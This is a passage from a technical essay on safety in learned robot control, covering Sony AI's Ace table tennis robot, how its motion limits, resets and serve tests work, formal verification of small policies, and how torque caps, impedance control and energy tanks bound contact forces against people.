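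- The final state lies in the control invariant set $\mathcal X_\infty$, which the engineers compute in advance.
- The final position and velocity match the target. The version that Dürr and colleagues give tolerates a small deviation here, presumably so that rounding errors can't make the problem unsolvable.

There are four unknown jerks, and the target uses up two degrees of freedom, which leaves two for smoothing the path. The objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which software can solve quickly without getting stuck in a local optimum. Richter and colleagues measured an average solving time of 2.5 microseconds for one joint. The mapping takes longer, about 23 microseconds, because it has to find the centre and the edge of the polygon. Spread over four processor cores, the computation for all eight joints takes 0.07 milliseconds on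 average and 0.47 at worst.

The joint controllers need a new reference position every millisecond, so the software reads 32 positions off the curve. The rate of these references is 1,000 hertz, which Sony AI's project website, *Ace Research Project*, incorrectly gives as the rate of the policy.

The program checks the limits only every 8 milliseconds, and a joint could exceed them in between. If its acceleration falls from 10 to −10 rad/s² within one interval, its speed is the same at both ends but 0.02 rad/s higher in the middle. Richter and colleagues therefore tighten the position and velocity limits slightly. The margin guarantees that the references at every millisecond, and the velocities, accelerations and jerks calculated from them, stay within the original limits. Setting the jerk separately for each millisecond would require 32 unknowns per joint instead of four, and a far more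 complicated control invariant set.

These steps also run during training. In *Approximate Python Code* (2026), which accompanies the *Nature* paper, the policy's action goes to the optimiser, and only the resulting trajectory reaches the simulated robot. The first 200,000 training steps use random actions, which still produce motions within the limits.

### A reset with every segment

The optimiser can't prevent collisions because it solves a separate problem for each joint, while the racket's position depends on all eight. In Richter and colleagues' system, the policy has to learn to avoid the table and the robot's own links, and a separate program checks each movement before the arm makes it.

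After the software computes a segment, it plans a reset trajectory from the end of that segment to a resting posture. It solves nearly the same optimisation problem as for the segment, but the target is a standstill at a given position, and the number of 8-millisecond intervals can vary. For each joint, the software finds a nearly minimal number of intervals by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. The reset uses the same limits, time steps and control invariant set as the segments, so the planner can find a reset from the end of any permitted segment.

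The software then checks both the segment and its reset for collisions. If it predicts a collision in either, the robot runs the previous reset. That reset begins where the segment the arm is already executing ends, so the arm can switch to it without a jump. Kiemel and Kröger use the same fallback idea, but Ace makes decisions three times as often.

Ace probably loses the point if a reset interrupts a swing. But resets are also a normal part of play, because they return the arm to a ready position between shots. In seven of the April 2025 games, the software selected from a set of resting postures that let the racket move quickly in many directions, based on where Ace was aiming its shot. Ace won five of those seven games.

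The software gathers its inputs 5 milliseconds before the current segment ends, so all of these steps have to finish within that time. The policy network takes about 0.5 milliseconds, the reset 0.5 to 1.0 and the collision checks 0.7 to 1.5, while the mapping and optimisation add little. The total is about 3 milliseconds, which leaves a reserve for cases such as an unusually long reset. Gathering the inputs early also means that the ball measurements are 5 milliseconds older when the next segment starts. Adding 10.2 milliseconds for perception and 5 for communication and the motors, Dürr and colleagues arrive at a total delay of 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite human players.

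### Results against human players

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals under International Table Tennis Federation rules. The elite players had trained for at least ten years and practised about 20 hours a week. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that it lost to both professionals but won a game against one of them. In December 2025, Ace beat two more elite players and one of two other professionals.

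Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace beat seven of them at least once, including Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in women's singles, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Some of the matches were internal tests without external umpires, but in umpired matches Ace also beat all four of its professional opponents at least once. It won every match against Kihara and Hirano, half of those against Igarashi and a third of those against Ryuzaki.

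A policy confined to safe motions can therefore play at a professional level, at least in a sport where the robot stands at a fixed table and the obstacles don't move. It is harder to say how much the confinement contributed, because between the first matches and the last, Sony AI enlarged the networks, trained on shots from stronger opponents, improved the physics models, removed over 4 kg from the robot and fitted stronger motors to the first two joints. The stronger motors and lighter parts gave the robot more torque in reserve, which allowed much higher acceleration at the second joint.

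### How often the policy should decide

Dürr and colleagues retrained the policy to make decisions at 62.5, 15.6 and 7.8 hertz instead of its usual 31.25. To compare the versions on realistic shots, they replayed sensor recordings of 139 serves and 484 strokes that people had played against Ace, then simulated the robot's response and the ball's flight after the racket hit it. The policy returned the most balls at its usual rate.

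At 62.5 hertz, the policy reacts sooner but makes twice as many decisions per shot. The reward comes only when the shot is over, so training has to work out which of these decisions mattered. Dürr and colleagues suspect this caused the drop. Kiemel and Kröger's ball-balancing policy also did better at 20 hertz than at 240. At 7.8 hertz, Ace's policy reacts more slowly. Each segment lasts 128 milliseconds, and a ball moving at 10 m/s covers almost half the length of the table in that time.

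The best rate may also depend on the training method. The ablation used only three training runs per setting. Richter and colleagues later found that a policy with larger networks and a newer learning algorithm kept most of its performance at 7.8 hertz. They measured this in simulation, without the recorded shots, so it doesn't directly contradict the ablation, but it suggests that part of the loss at low rates came from training rather than the robot's slower reactions.

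The same experiments compared Ace's mapping with four alternatives. In one, the policy chose a position and velocity from the joint's full range, and the optimiser came as close to them as the limits allowed. In the other three, the policy chose a single number per joint (a position, a velocity or an acceleration) from a safe range, using Kiemel and Kröger's software. Richter and colleagues trained five policies for each version and tested them on 1,000 simulated shots. With the first learning algorithm, Ace's mapping gave a significantly higher return rate, more topspin and faster shots than the alternatives. Backspin and aim did not differ significantly. When the policy chose only an acceleration, three of the five policies returned fewer than half of the balls.

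All five versions have the motion limits built into the software, so the comparison shows how the mapping affects learning, not safety. When the policy outputs a single number per joint, the software determines the rest of the movement, which limits the strokes available to the policy. When the policy can output the full range of positions and velocities, many different outputs produce almost the same motion, and the policy wastes attempts on them. The larger networks and the newer algorithm improved every version and narrowed the gaps, but no alternative was significantly better than Ace's mapping on any measure, and the lead of Ace's mapping widened again at 7.8 hertz.

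### What protects the player

The optimiser bounds position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. According to Richter and colleagues, these limits are meant to prevent excessive torques, but the program never calculates a torque. Since the torque at one joint also depends on how the others move, the motors are safe from overload only if the engineers chose limits that hold for the worst combination of posture and movement. A torque check like Kiemel and Kröger's would fit next to the collision check, but it would have to be much faster. On one arm, their two checks together took 20 milliseconds per decision, four times the total time Ace has.

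The collision check covers the table and the robot itself, whose shapes and positions the software knows. It depends on the arm moving as planned. Ace's joints are very predictable. For one of them, Dürr and colleagues found that the simulated and measured positions differed by at most about 0.0001 radians, which is a tenth of a millimetre at the end of a one-metre link. But the check doesn't include the opponent, so a reset that passes it can still hit a person who has stepped into the arm's path.

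The limits do little to protect a person, as the racket's top speed shows. The racket moved at up to 11.5 m/s when it hit the ball, but the highest speed in any of Ace's movements was 19.8 m/s (about 71 km/h), during a reset. A reset takes nearly the shortest possible time, so it drives the joints close to their limits, whereas a stroke also has to meet the ball at the right angle. Resets protect the robot and the table, but the fastest one was the most dangerous movement for anyone in its way, because 19.8 m/s means about three times as much energy as 11.5 m/s for the same moving mass.

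Sony AI protected people by keeping them away from the arm. Dürr and colleagues told players to stay out of its working area and installed a light curtain, a sensor that detects when something crosses a plane of light beams. Early in the project, people near the robot also wore helmets, pads and glasses. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) says the team dropped some of this equipment as it validated the robot and obtained a safety certification. Thumm and Althoff's shield would let a person share the arm's space, but it makes the arm slow down or stop whenever the person comes too close, which would make it hard to keep up a rally.

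Table tennis makes it easy to keep people and the robot apart, since the players stand at opposite ends of a table. The joint position limits also help indirectly by fixing the area the racket can reach. Ace used an area of 2.3 by 2.4 metres in the matches, but it could reach 3.6 by 3.6 metres, and people have to stay out of the larger area.

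## What a person or monitor can check

Ace's engineers could test every serve before a match, but not every rally stroke, because the policy composes those during play. Both are easier to inspect than torques, but in different ways. A motion primitive can reduce the number of outputs, give them a physical meaning, allow a check before the arm moves, or restrict the robot to a set of movements small enough to test completely, though few designs do all four.

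### Counting the outputs

A policy that sends torques to an eight-joint arm like Ace's 1,000 times a second outputs 8,000 numbers a second. Ace's rally policy outputs 16 numbers every 32 milliseconds, or 500 a second. Each of its decisions contains twice as many numbers as a torque command, but it decides 32 times less often. For each serve, software picks one movement from a library of about 15.

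*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier table tennis robot from Google DeepMind that also has eight joints. A high-level controller picks one of 17 skills each time the opponent hits the ball. Each skill is a small neural network that outputs a velocity for every joint 50 times a second.

| Output for an eight-joint arm | Numbers per decision | Decisions | Numbers per second |
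|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | 8 | 1,000 per second | 8,000 |
| Ace, rally | 16 | 31.25 per second | 500 |
| Google DeepMind's robot, within a skill | 8 | 50 per second | 400 |
| Google DeepMind's robot, choice of skill | one of 17 | one per incoming ball | – |
| Ace, serve | one of about 15 | one per serve | – |

Ace's 500 numbers determine a path that a program can check as a whole, and this matters more than how few numbers there are. A torque policy slowed to 50 hertz would output only 400 numbers a second, but its motion would be as hard to predict as before.

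### What the numbers mean

Torques also have a physical meaning, and they are easier to interpret than Ace's raw outputs. The effect of Ace's outputs depends on the joint's state, so the same pair of outputs can speed a joint up at one moment and slow it down at another. A monitor should therefore record the resulting positions and velocities, or the path itself, instead of the network's outputs.

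An engineer can read the goal and duration of a dynamic movement primitive, but can hardly interpret its weights. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the primitive's parameters generally don't correspond to anything meaningful in the task when the demonstrations are recorded only as joint angles, and that the problem gets worse with more joints. Latent codes are compact, but a person usually can't interpret them.

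Named skills are the easiest to read, though a name only records what the designer intended. For each skill, the robot built by D'Ambrosio and colleagues also stores estimates of how often it returns a given kind of ball, how fast it hits and where the ball lands. A monitor could use this record to notice when a skill begins to behave unusually. D'Ambrosio and colleagues call their design more interpretable than a single large policy, which is a fair description of how it chooses skills. But within each skill, a network with about 10,000 parameters controls the arm, and the skill's name doesn't help anyone predict the arm's next velocity.

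### What people find in a log

A person can't check Ace's motion segments as they run, because Ace starts seven new ones within an elite player's reaction time. People can inspect a library of primitives beforehand or a log afterwards.

Few studies measure how well they do this. In the most relevant one, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked 70 non-experts to diagnose why a simulated robot had stopped while moving objects around a kitchen. The robot's actions were close to named skills: move, segment, detect, find a grasp, grasp, lift and place. Participants diagnosed six failures unaided, then twelve more. For these twelve, one group still received no explanation, while the others were told which action had failed. Some of those groups were also told the last successful action, the cause, or both.

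Explanations that included the cause improved diagnosis significantly more than those that didn't, because the same failure can have causes that need different remedies. If "detect" fails, the object may be hidden or absent, and "Robot could not find the object" fits both cases. Including the last successful action also seemed to help, since participants who received it improved significantly more than those who received no explanation.

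A log of primitives can show where a task stopped, but often not why. Das and colleagues trained a network to generate fuller explanations of failures from the robot's state. In an office not seen during training, it gave the correct explanation about 82 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. In a second study with 41 participants, explanations from the best run helped about as much as handwritten ones, although the groups of 12 to 15 people were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

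None of this shows that primitives are easier to diagnose than torques, because no group saw joint-level data. The participants also explained failures that had already happened, which is easier than catching one in advance. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) comes closer to the harder task, because its participants learn how two robots behave and then predict their actions in new surroundings. But the robots move through grids of 12 and 30 squares with actions such as "up" and "pick up", and the study compares ways of teaching people, not ways of representing actions. It is plausible that people catch more faults when a policy outputs primitives, but this has hardly been tested.

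### Testing every serve

A serve can be a fixed movement because the robot tosses the ball itself. Dürr and colleagues generated Ace's serves in simulation with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates and changes them at random. They added a serve to the library only after at least 20 executions with a failure rate below 5 percent. The library held 15 serves for the matches against elite players and 13 for those against professionals.

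With exactly 20 executions, a rate below 5 percent means no failures at all, since a single one would be 5 percent. If a serve's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, it passes with probability

$$(1-p)^{20}.$$

A serve that fails 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure, and one that fails 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance. Twenty clean trials show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, the engineers would need 59 clean trials.

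A serve's perfect test record is weaker evidence of reliability if engineers used that record to select the serve for the library. If they tested 100 candidates 20 times each, and every candidate failed 10 percent of the time on average, about 12 would enter the library with a perfect record. Pooling the results of all the accepted serves doesn't solve this, because the pool leaves out the failures of the rejected ones.

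The test is strict enough for table tennis. Ace served 194 times in its seven matches of April 2025, about 28 times per match, so a 5 percent failure rate would lose it one or two points a match. The test would be far too lenient for a failure that injures someone. Showing that such a failure happens less than once in 10,000 executions takes about 30,000 trials of each movement without a failure.

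The commanded path of a fixed serve is the same every time, so a program can check it once for joint limits and for collisions with the table, and the result holds for every later execution that tracks the path closely. Repeated trials are needed only for what varies, such as the toss and the contact between ball and racket. The strongest argument for a finite library is that every commanded movement in it can be checked this way.

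Google DeepMind's robot chooses from 17 skills, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues count this finite set as one advantage of their design. Once they have tested a skill on the real robot, they don't have to test it again, whereas a single large policy needs a full set of tests whenever its weights change. All the skills start from the same pose, so the previous skill has little effect on how the next one begins. But each skill reacts to the ball, so the 17 skills can produce an unlimited number of movements, and tests can't cover them all.

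Ace's rally policy also has too many possible outputs to test them all. Even if each of its 16 numbers could take only three values, there would be 43 million possible segments from a single starting state, and the arm would need 16 days to perform them all. Tests against people therefore cover only a sample. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the work on Ace's serves, told Sony AI that new opponents sometimes reveal flaws that weren't visible before.

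### Proving something about every choice

Formal verification can cover inputs that no test has tried. The engineer describes a set of inputs $P$ and an unwanted set of outputs $Q$, and a solver searches for an input $x$ to the network $N$ with

$$x\in P\quad\text{and}\quad N(x)\in Q .$$

It either returns such an input, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists. In practice it may also run out of time.

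*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes such a check for a small wheeled robot. The robot's network receives seven distance readings and the direction and distance of the target, and has two hidden layers of 16 units each. It chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot turns on the spot, so only a forward step can cause a collision. A solver can therefore check whether the robot could hit something in the next step by searching for any reading with an obstacle just ahead and a free direction to one side for which the network chooses "forward". This search involves only the network and needs no model of motors, wheels or friction.

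Amir and colleagues trained 780 networks, all with success rates of at least 96 percent in training, and used a solver to check each for three kinds of collision and three kinds of endless turning. Of the 780, 752 could drive the robot into an avoidable obstacle, and only two passed all six checks. The training scores didn't distinguish those two from the rest. One counterexample doesn't mean that a network fails often, and some of the sensor readings that lead to failures may rarely occur in a real room. A faster method, which searches for bad inputs by following the network's gradients, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the solver found, and it can't prove that there are none.

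The fixed turns also made it possible to check several decisions in a row. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighbouring distance sensors. After a right turn, the readings $(l_1,\dots,l_7)$ become $(l_2,\dots,l_8)$, so six of the seven are already known. If the network outputs the same turn twelve times in a row, the robot completes a full circle, is back where it started, and will spin forever.

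Even so, long sequences took much longer to check. The solver usually answered questions about one decision within seconds and about two within minutes. Questions about twelve usually took hours, and about 29 percent of them hit the 12-hour limit. A torque policy at 1,000 hertz makes twelve decisions in 12 milliseconds, during which an arm barely moves. If each decision selects a one-second movement, twelve decisions cover 12 seconds. The proof can also leave out the motion limits, because the trajectory generator already enforces them.

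Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked a larger system, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Once a second, its 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units, choose between flying straight and four fixed rates of turn. Bak and Tran round the state to a grid and work backwards from every possible collision. Because each command has a known effect, they can calculate exactly which states it would turn into a given state one second later. They then run the networks on those earlier states to see whether they would choose that command.

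Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 cases and usually found an unsafe one in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same situations. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the other's path. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a large server. The proof assumes perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight. Random simulation would have been a poor substitute, because when the two aircraft were also closing in altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found a collision only about one time in 14.

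Bak and Tran's method works for networks of any size because it only runs them, but the number of inputs has to be small. The block-lifting policy of Azimi and colleagues receives an image with 12,288 colour values, far too many for a grid. Other solvers analyse the network itself, but according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), many of them handle only simple networks of modest depth, while the best current policies use transformers and diffusion models. The paper adds that researchers have done far less work on verifying hierarchical policies, in which one part chooses what another carries out. For a large camera-based policy, an engineer can usually check each movement before it runs, but can't prove in advance which movement the policy will choose.

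### Why the policy chose it

A person or monitor can read which motion a policy has selected, but not why. A smooth reach toward the wrong cup looks just like a smooth reach toward the right one, so a monitor that checks only the joint limits will pass both. To catch the error, it must also check the target against the cup the person asked for.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) breaks the internal activity of three vision-language-action models into features, labels them as, for example, directions of movement or gripper commands, and tests whether they can be used to detect and explain failures. The real robot made too few attempts for a separate test set.

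Even a correct reading of the network's internal state may not predict what the robot will do. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studies policies that favour the original target after the instruction has changed. The new instruction still affects the actions that the network predicts at intermediate stages. A monitor that found the new target represented in the network could therefore wrongly predict that the arm would go there.

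Checking movements one at a time also misses how they combine, and 17 skills can form about 1.4 million different sequences of five. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that chooses the parameters of a whole series of primitives together, using a prediction of how likely each is to succeed. Such predictions can expose a weak plan. If each of ten steps independently has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 percent. But the predictions estimate whether the robot will finish the task, and every step of a harmful task can be likely to succeed.

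## Contact forces, which motion limits do not bound

A robot that assembles parts or hands someone a cup has to touch things, and a movement that passes every check on position, speed, acceleration and jerk can still press too hard. Suppose a path takes the hand slowly to a point in what the software believes is free space, but a wall stands 5 cm short of that point. The hand stops at the wall while the target moves on. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness $K$ of 1,000 N/m, it ends up pushing with

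$$F = K\,(x_{\mathrm{ref}}-x) = 1000\cdot 0.05 = 50\ \text{N},$$

about the weight of 5 kg. At 10,000 N/m, the push would be 500 N. If the target moves at 1 cm/s, the force builds up over five seconds. After that, the commanded speed, acceleration and jerk are all zero, and the arm keeps pushing.

The guarantees from the earlier sections can conflict with safe contact because they depend on a small tracking error. Engineers often keep this error small by making the controller stiff, but a stiff controller pushes harder when something blocks the path.

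The real speed can also exceed its limit if the obstacle gives way. In the example, the controller's virtual spring stores $\tfrac12\cdot1000\cdot0.05^2=1.25$ J. If the moving part of the arm acts like a 3 kg mass and damping is low, the hand jumps forward at up to 0.9 m/s while the commanded speed is still zero.

### The case for capping torque

A torque cap bounds a steady push much more directly than a speed limit does. When the arm stands still, and leaving gravity aside, the motors have to supply exactly the torque $J^{\top}f$ from the rigid-body equation. For a force at right angles to a lever of length $r$, this is $\tau = rf$. With a cap of 87 N m, a hand 0.8 m from the joint can push with at most

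$$\frac{87}{0.8}\approx 109\ \text{N},$$

whatever the policy asks for and wherever the wall is.

The figure depends on posture. At a distance of 0.2 m, the same cap permits 435 N. An almost straight arm pushing along its own length has a short lever at every joint, so small torques can produce very large forces. Gravity also affects the figure. If the shoulder needs 40 N m to hold the arm up, a cap on total torque permits 59 N upward but 159 N downward, because the arm's weight adds to the downward push. Software can correct for this by capping only the torque beyond what gravity requires.

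A designer can cap torques without letting the policy command them, by limiting the output of the low-level controller beneath the trajectory generator. But once the controller reaches the cap, the arm falls behind its path, and any check that assumed close tracking no longer holds. A torque cap also doesn't limit speed, so it can't prevent a hard impact.

### Impacts

In an impact, the moving mass $m$ and its speed $v$ matter most. If the body part that the robot hits can't move away and acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, the robot stops once the spring has absorbed its kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$. The peak force is then

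$$F_{\mathrm{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers, specifies a spring of 75 N/mm for measuring such impacts on a hand. A 4 kg mass that hits this spring at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of 274 N. Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the mass raises it by 41 percent. Speed limits therefore help a lot, provided the engineer includes the robot's payload in the mass. This calculation leaves out the motors, which add to the force if the controller keeps driving toward a target behind the person.

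### Making the arm softer

Impedance control makes the hand respond to contact like a spring and damper of chosen stiffness. The controller calculates a force

$$f = K\,(x_{\mathrm{ref}}-x) + D\,(\dot x_{\mathrm{ref}}-\dot x)$$

and converts it into joint torques with $J^{\top}$. It resembles the feedback law for a single joint, but the engineer sets the stiffness $K$ and damping $D$ for the hand, and can choose different values for each direction. An arm that wipes a table can be stiff along the surface and soft toward it. At 200 N/m, the push against the wall falls from 50 N to 10. The price is accuracy, since an unexpected 3 kg load would make the hand sag by about 15 cm.

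Limits on motion can help a soft controller keep contact forces down. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, pass a policy's commands through limits on speed, acceleration and jerk before an impedance controller tracks them. In one test, a Franka arm moved against a hard surface until the measured force exceeded 10 N, which the software checked only ten times a second. The force peaked at 22.5 N, compared with 33.9 N for the most similar of four other controllers, which tracked a path through free space equally well. Two simpler controllers reached 45.0 and 46.5 N.

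The fourth controller limited the position error that the spring can act on, so the spring force could not exceed $K$ times that limit. Its force peaked at 28.2 N, but it lagged the path by an average of 10 cm in one direction, compared with 1.7 cm for the full system. The controllers also differ in how they account for the arm's inertia, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the motion limits. Johannsmeier and Narang state that they provide no worst-case force guarantee.

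### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

No single stiffness suits every part of a task, so some designers let the policy set the stiffness as part of its action. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a four-legged robot, on the grounds that fixed gains limit how far the legs can yield and that torque policies have to update more often to perform as well.

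*ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) tested the idea on simulated human bodies. The policy has to reproduce a recorded movement together with the forces the person's feet exerted on the ground. The data covers 129 participants and six activities, including walking, running and jumping. One hundred times a second, the policy outputs a stiffness, a damping value and a position offset for each of 15 joints. A feedback law recalculates the torques five times between decisions. The table gives averages over the six activities for people whose other recordings were in the training data. Survival drops when a simulated body falls before the recording ends.

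| Policy's output | Survival | Joint-angle error | Correlation with vertical force | Correlation with sideways force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, stiffness and damping | 96.9% | 2.28° | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Offset only, fixed gains | 93.0% | 2.91° | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Torque | 95.4% | 4.48° | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The torque policy matched the vertical forces slightly better, but its joint-angle error was twice that of the policy with learned gains. When Jammot and Özdil delayed the policy's observations by 20 milliseconds, survival was 93.5 percent with learned gains, 65.6 percent with fixed gains and 3.3 percent with torques. A feedback law below the policy still reacts to the current state, whereas a torque policy has to make every correction from delayed observations. Much of the drop with fixed gains came from how the simulator calculated damping, and fixed-gain survival was 84 to 89 percent when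 damping was calculated in other ways.

Jammot and Özdil derive two bounds on the gains. First, if the policy can shift the target by at most $\alpha$ radians, a joint on its reference path can produce a torque of at most $\alpha K_p$. To reproduce the recorded force, it therefore needs

$$K_p \ \ge\ \frac{\max_t|\tau^*(t)|}{\alpha},$$

where $\tau^*$ is the torque that the recorded motion and force require. The second bound concerns damping. The simulator holds each torque constant for a step of $h$ seconds, so damping alone changes the velocity of a joint with inertia $I$ from $\dot q$ to $(1-K_d h/I)\,\dot q$. If $K_d$ exceeds $2I/h$, the velocity changes sign and grows with every step. For a single test joint, the bounds came to at least 32 N m/rad of stiffness and less than 20 N m s/rad of damping.

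Satisfying both bounds with fixed gains is difficult. When the foot is on the ground, the ankle needs high stiffness and enough damping to match. When the foot is in the air, the ankle moves only a small mass and tolerates little damping. The policy learned to vary ankle stiffness during a walking stride, raising it from 0.6 times its standard value at heel strike to 1.5 times at push-off.

These bounds keep forces accurate and the simulation stable, but they don't protect people from contact forces. The first is a minimum stiffness, whereas safe contact requires a maximum. In ImpedanceMimic, the policy can raise a joint's stiffness to about 3.5 times the standard value. If a policy could scale the stiffness of the 1,000 N/m controller by the same factor, it could increase the push against the wall from 50 N to about 175 N. A designer who lets the policy set the stiffness should therefore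 choose the upper limit with contact in mind, or cap the torque as well.

### Energy budgets

An energy tank is a running account of the energy that a controller may still release. In Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, the software multiplies the hand's commanded force $f$ and its velocity $v$ to get the power, $p=|f^{\top}v|$. Leaving aside energy that flows back into the tank, it then scales the command by

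$$\gamma = \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{P_{\max}}{p},\ \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\Big),$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power limit, $E$ is the energy left in the tank and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. Each step then costs $\gamma p\,\Delta t$. If the limit is 2 W and the arm pushes with 20 N at 0.2 m/s, which is 4 W, the software halves the command. With an empty tank, $\gamma$ is zero.

The system combines the tank with motion primitives. The policy outputs corrections to the weights of a probabilistic movement primitive, and an impedance controller tracks the resulting path. Huang and colleagues trained the policy to slide a tool along straight corridors, then tested it on a real Franka arm in a metre-long maze with bends and changes in height. The policy had no camera or map, but contacts with the walls supplied new points for the path to pass through. The comparison policy had the same tank but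 output a hand velocity at every step.

| Measure, real maze | Movement primitive | Step-by-step velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Force exceeded 5% of the time | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Jerk (root mean square) | 1.85 m/s³ | 2.70 m/s³ |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress within the time limit | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The primitive-based policy was gentler and more reliable, though slightly slower. Only that version used the impedance controller to follow a planned path, so the result supports the combination of primitives and controller rather than the primitives alone. The policy also revises the path during the movement, so a check made before the arm starts covers only the initial path.

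The arm exceeded the power limit 2.3 percent of the time. The formula also doesn't limit force when the hand is stationary against the wall. The hand's velocity is then zero, so the power is zero and the software doesn't reduce the command, whether the push is 50 N or 500 N. An energy tank could limit this force by subtracting the energy that goes into the virtual spring when the target moves. The force could then never exceed $\sqrt{2KE}$, where $K$ is the spring's stiffness and $E$ is the energy available in the tank. For a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 0.2 J of energy, the limit is 20 N.

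### Are torque policies gentler?

Some researchers argue that torque policies are safer in contact because no position controller keeps pushing against the obstacle. *SATA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot with a stuck leg. A position-based policy may keep driving the joint toward its target with torques high enough to damage the robot or hurt someone nearby, while a torque policy can let the leg yield. *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022) reported that a four-legged robot withstood larger disturbances with a torque policy than with a position-based one.

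Li and colleagues tested their torque policy on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, against two learned position-based policies and the manufacturer's own controller. The table shows successes in five trials.

| Controller | Sideways push | Soft ground | Low tunnel | Stomp from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque policy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Walk These Ways (position-based) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
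| Basic position-based policy | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's controller | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

In the tunnel, the robot kept crawling while the ceiling pressed it down to about half its normal height. This is evidence of compliance, but five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of only 55 percent, and the table doesn't report contact forces.

The torque policy also isn't a raw one. Its output passes through a simple model of a muscle,

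$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\,a\left(1-\operatorname{sign}(a)\,\frac{\dot q}{\dot q_{\max}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the smoothed output, between −1 and 1. The torque falls to zero as the joint approaches its speed limit in the direction of the push. Without this model, the robot never learned a coherent gait. The experiment therefore supports torque commands with a built-in, speed-dependent limit.

Compliance also has drawbacks. With a 5 kg load, which position-based controllers handle easily, the robot couldn't keep its body up while walking, and its lower legs hit the ground. *SAC-Loco* (2025) describes another torque policy, by Hartmann and colleagues, that yields to pushes from every direction but can't reliably hold its commanded speed while someone pushes it.

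Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply in *SoftMimic* that low gains or direct torque control do not always produce a soft robot, and that the reward and the training data matter most. A position-based policy can be soft even with fixed gains, because it can move the target position. Suppose a joint has a stiffness of 50 N m/rad and someone pushes it 0.2 radians off its path. The joint pushes back with 10 N m if the policy leaves the target where it was, but with only 1 N m if the policy moves the target 0.18 radians in the direction of the push.

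Researchers trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid to yield by a distance $F/K$ when a force $F$ acts on a hand, where the user sets $K$ between 40 and 1,000 N/m. The policy infers the force from the recent movement of the joints rather than measuring it. For comparison, they trained a stiff policy under the same pushes but rewarded it for staying on the path. In simulated collisions, the soft policy exerted nearly half the force of the stiff one. The soft policy was less accurate when nothing touched the robot, with a joint error of 5.0 degrees against 2.0 for the stiff policy in a box-lifting movement. Two later systems, *CompliantWBC* (2026) and *CompliantBot* (2026), also train humanoids to yield while using position targets and fixed gains.

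The reply is convincing about what position-based policies can do, but it weakens the safety case for both kinds of policy. If softness is learned from the reward and the training data, the network may still push hard in situations that training didn't cover. A torque cap, or a low fixed stiffness with a limit on the position error, bounds the force of a steady push whatever the network outputs.

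### What the standards limit

ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, has a section on power and force limiting, one way to let people and robots share a space without fences. ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots, into this standard. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be shown to be suitable. An annex gives non-binding limits for contact with people. According to The Robot Report, the companion standard for the robot itself, ISO 10218-1, also gained requirements for robots intended for collaborative applications.

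The standard covers workplaces. According to ISO's page about it (ISO, 2025), the standard excludes medical uses, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover a humanoid helping in someone's kitchen.

DGUV's 2017 sheet lists the limits that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. The force limits mark the threshold of minor injury. Most of the limits for a brief impact are twice those for clamping, where the person can't move away. The last column applies the formula for peak force to a 4 kg mass and the spring that DGUV specifies for each body region, ignoring any padding.

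| Body region | Clamping | Brief impact | Speed at which a 4 kg mass reaches the impact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 0.51 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 0.80 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.89 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 1.10 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | – |

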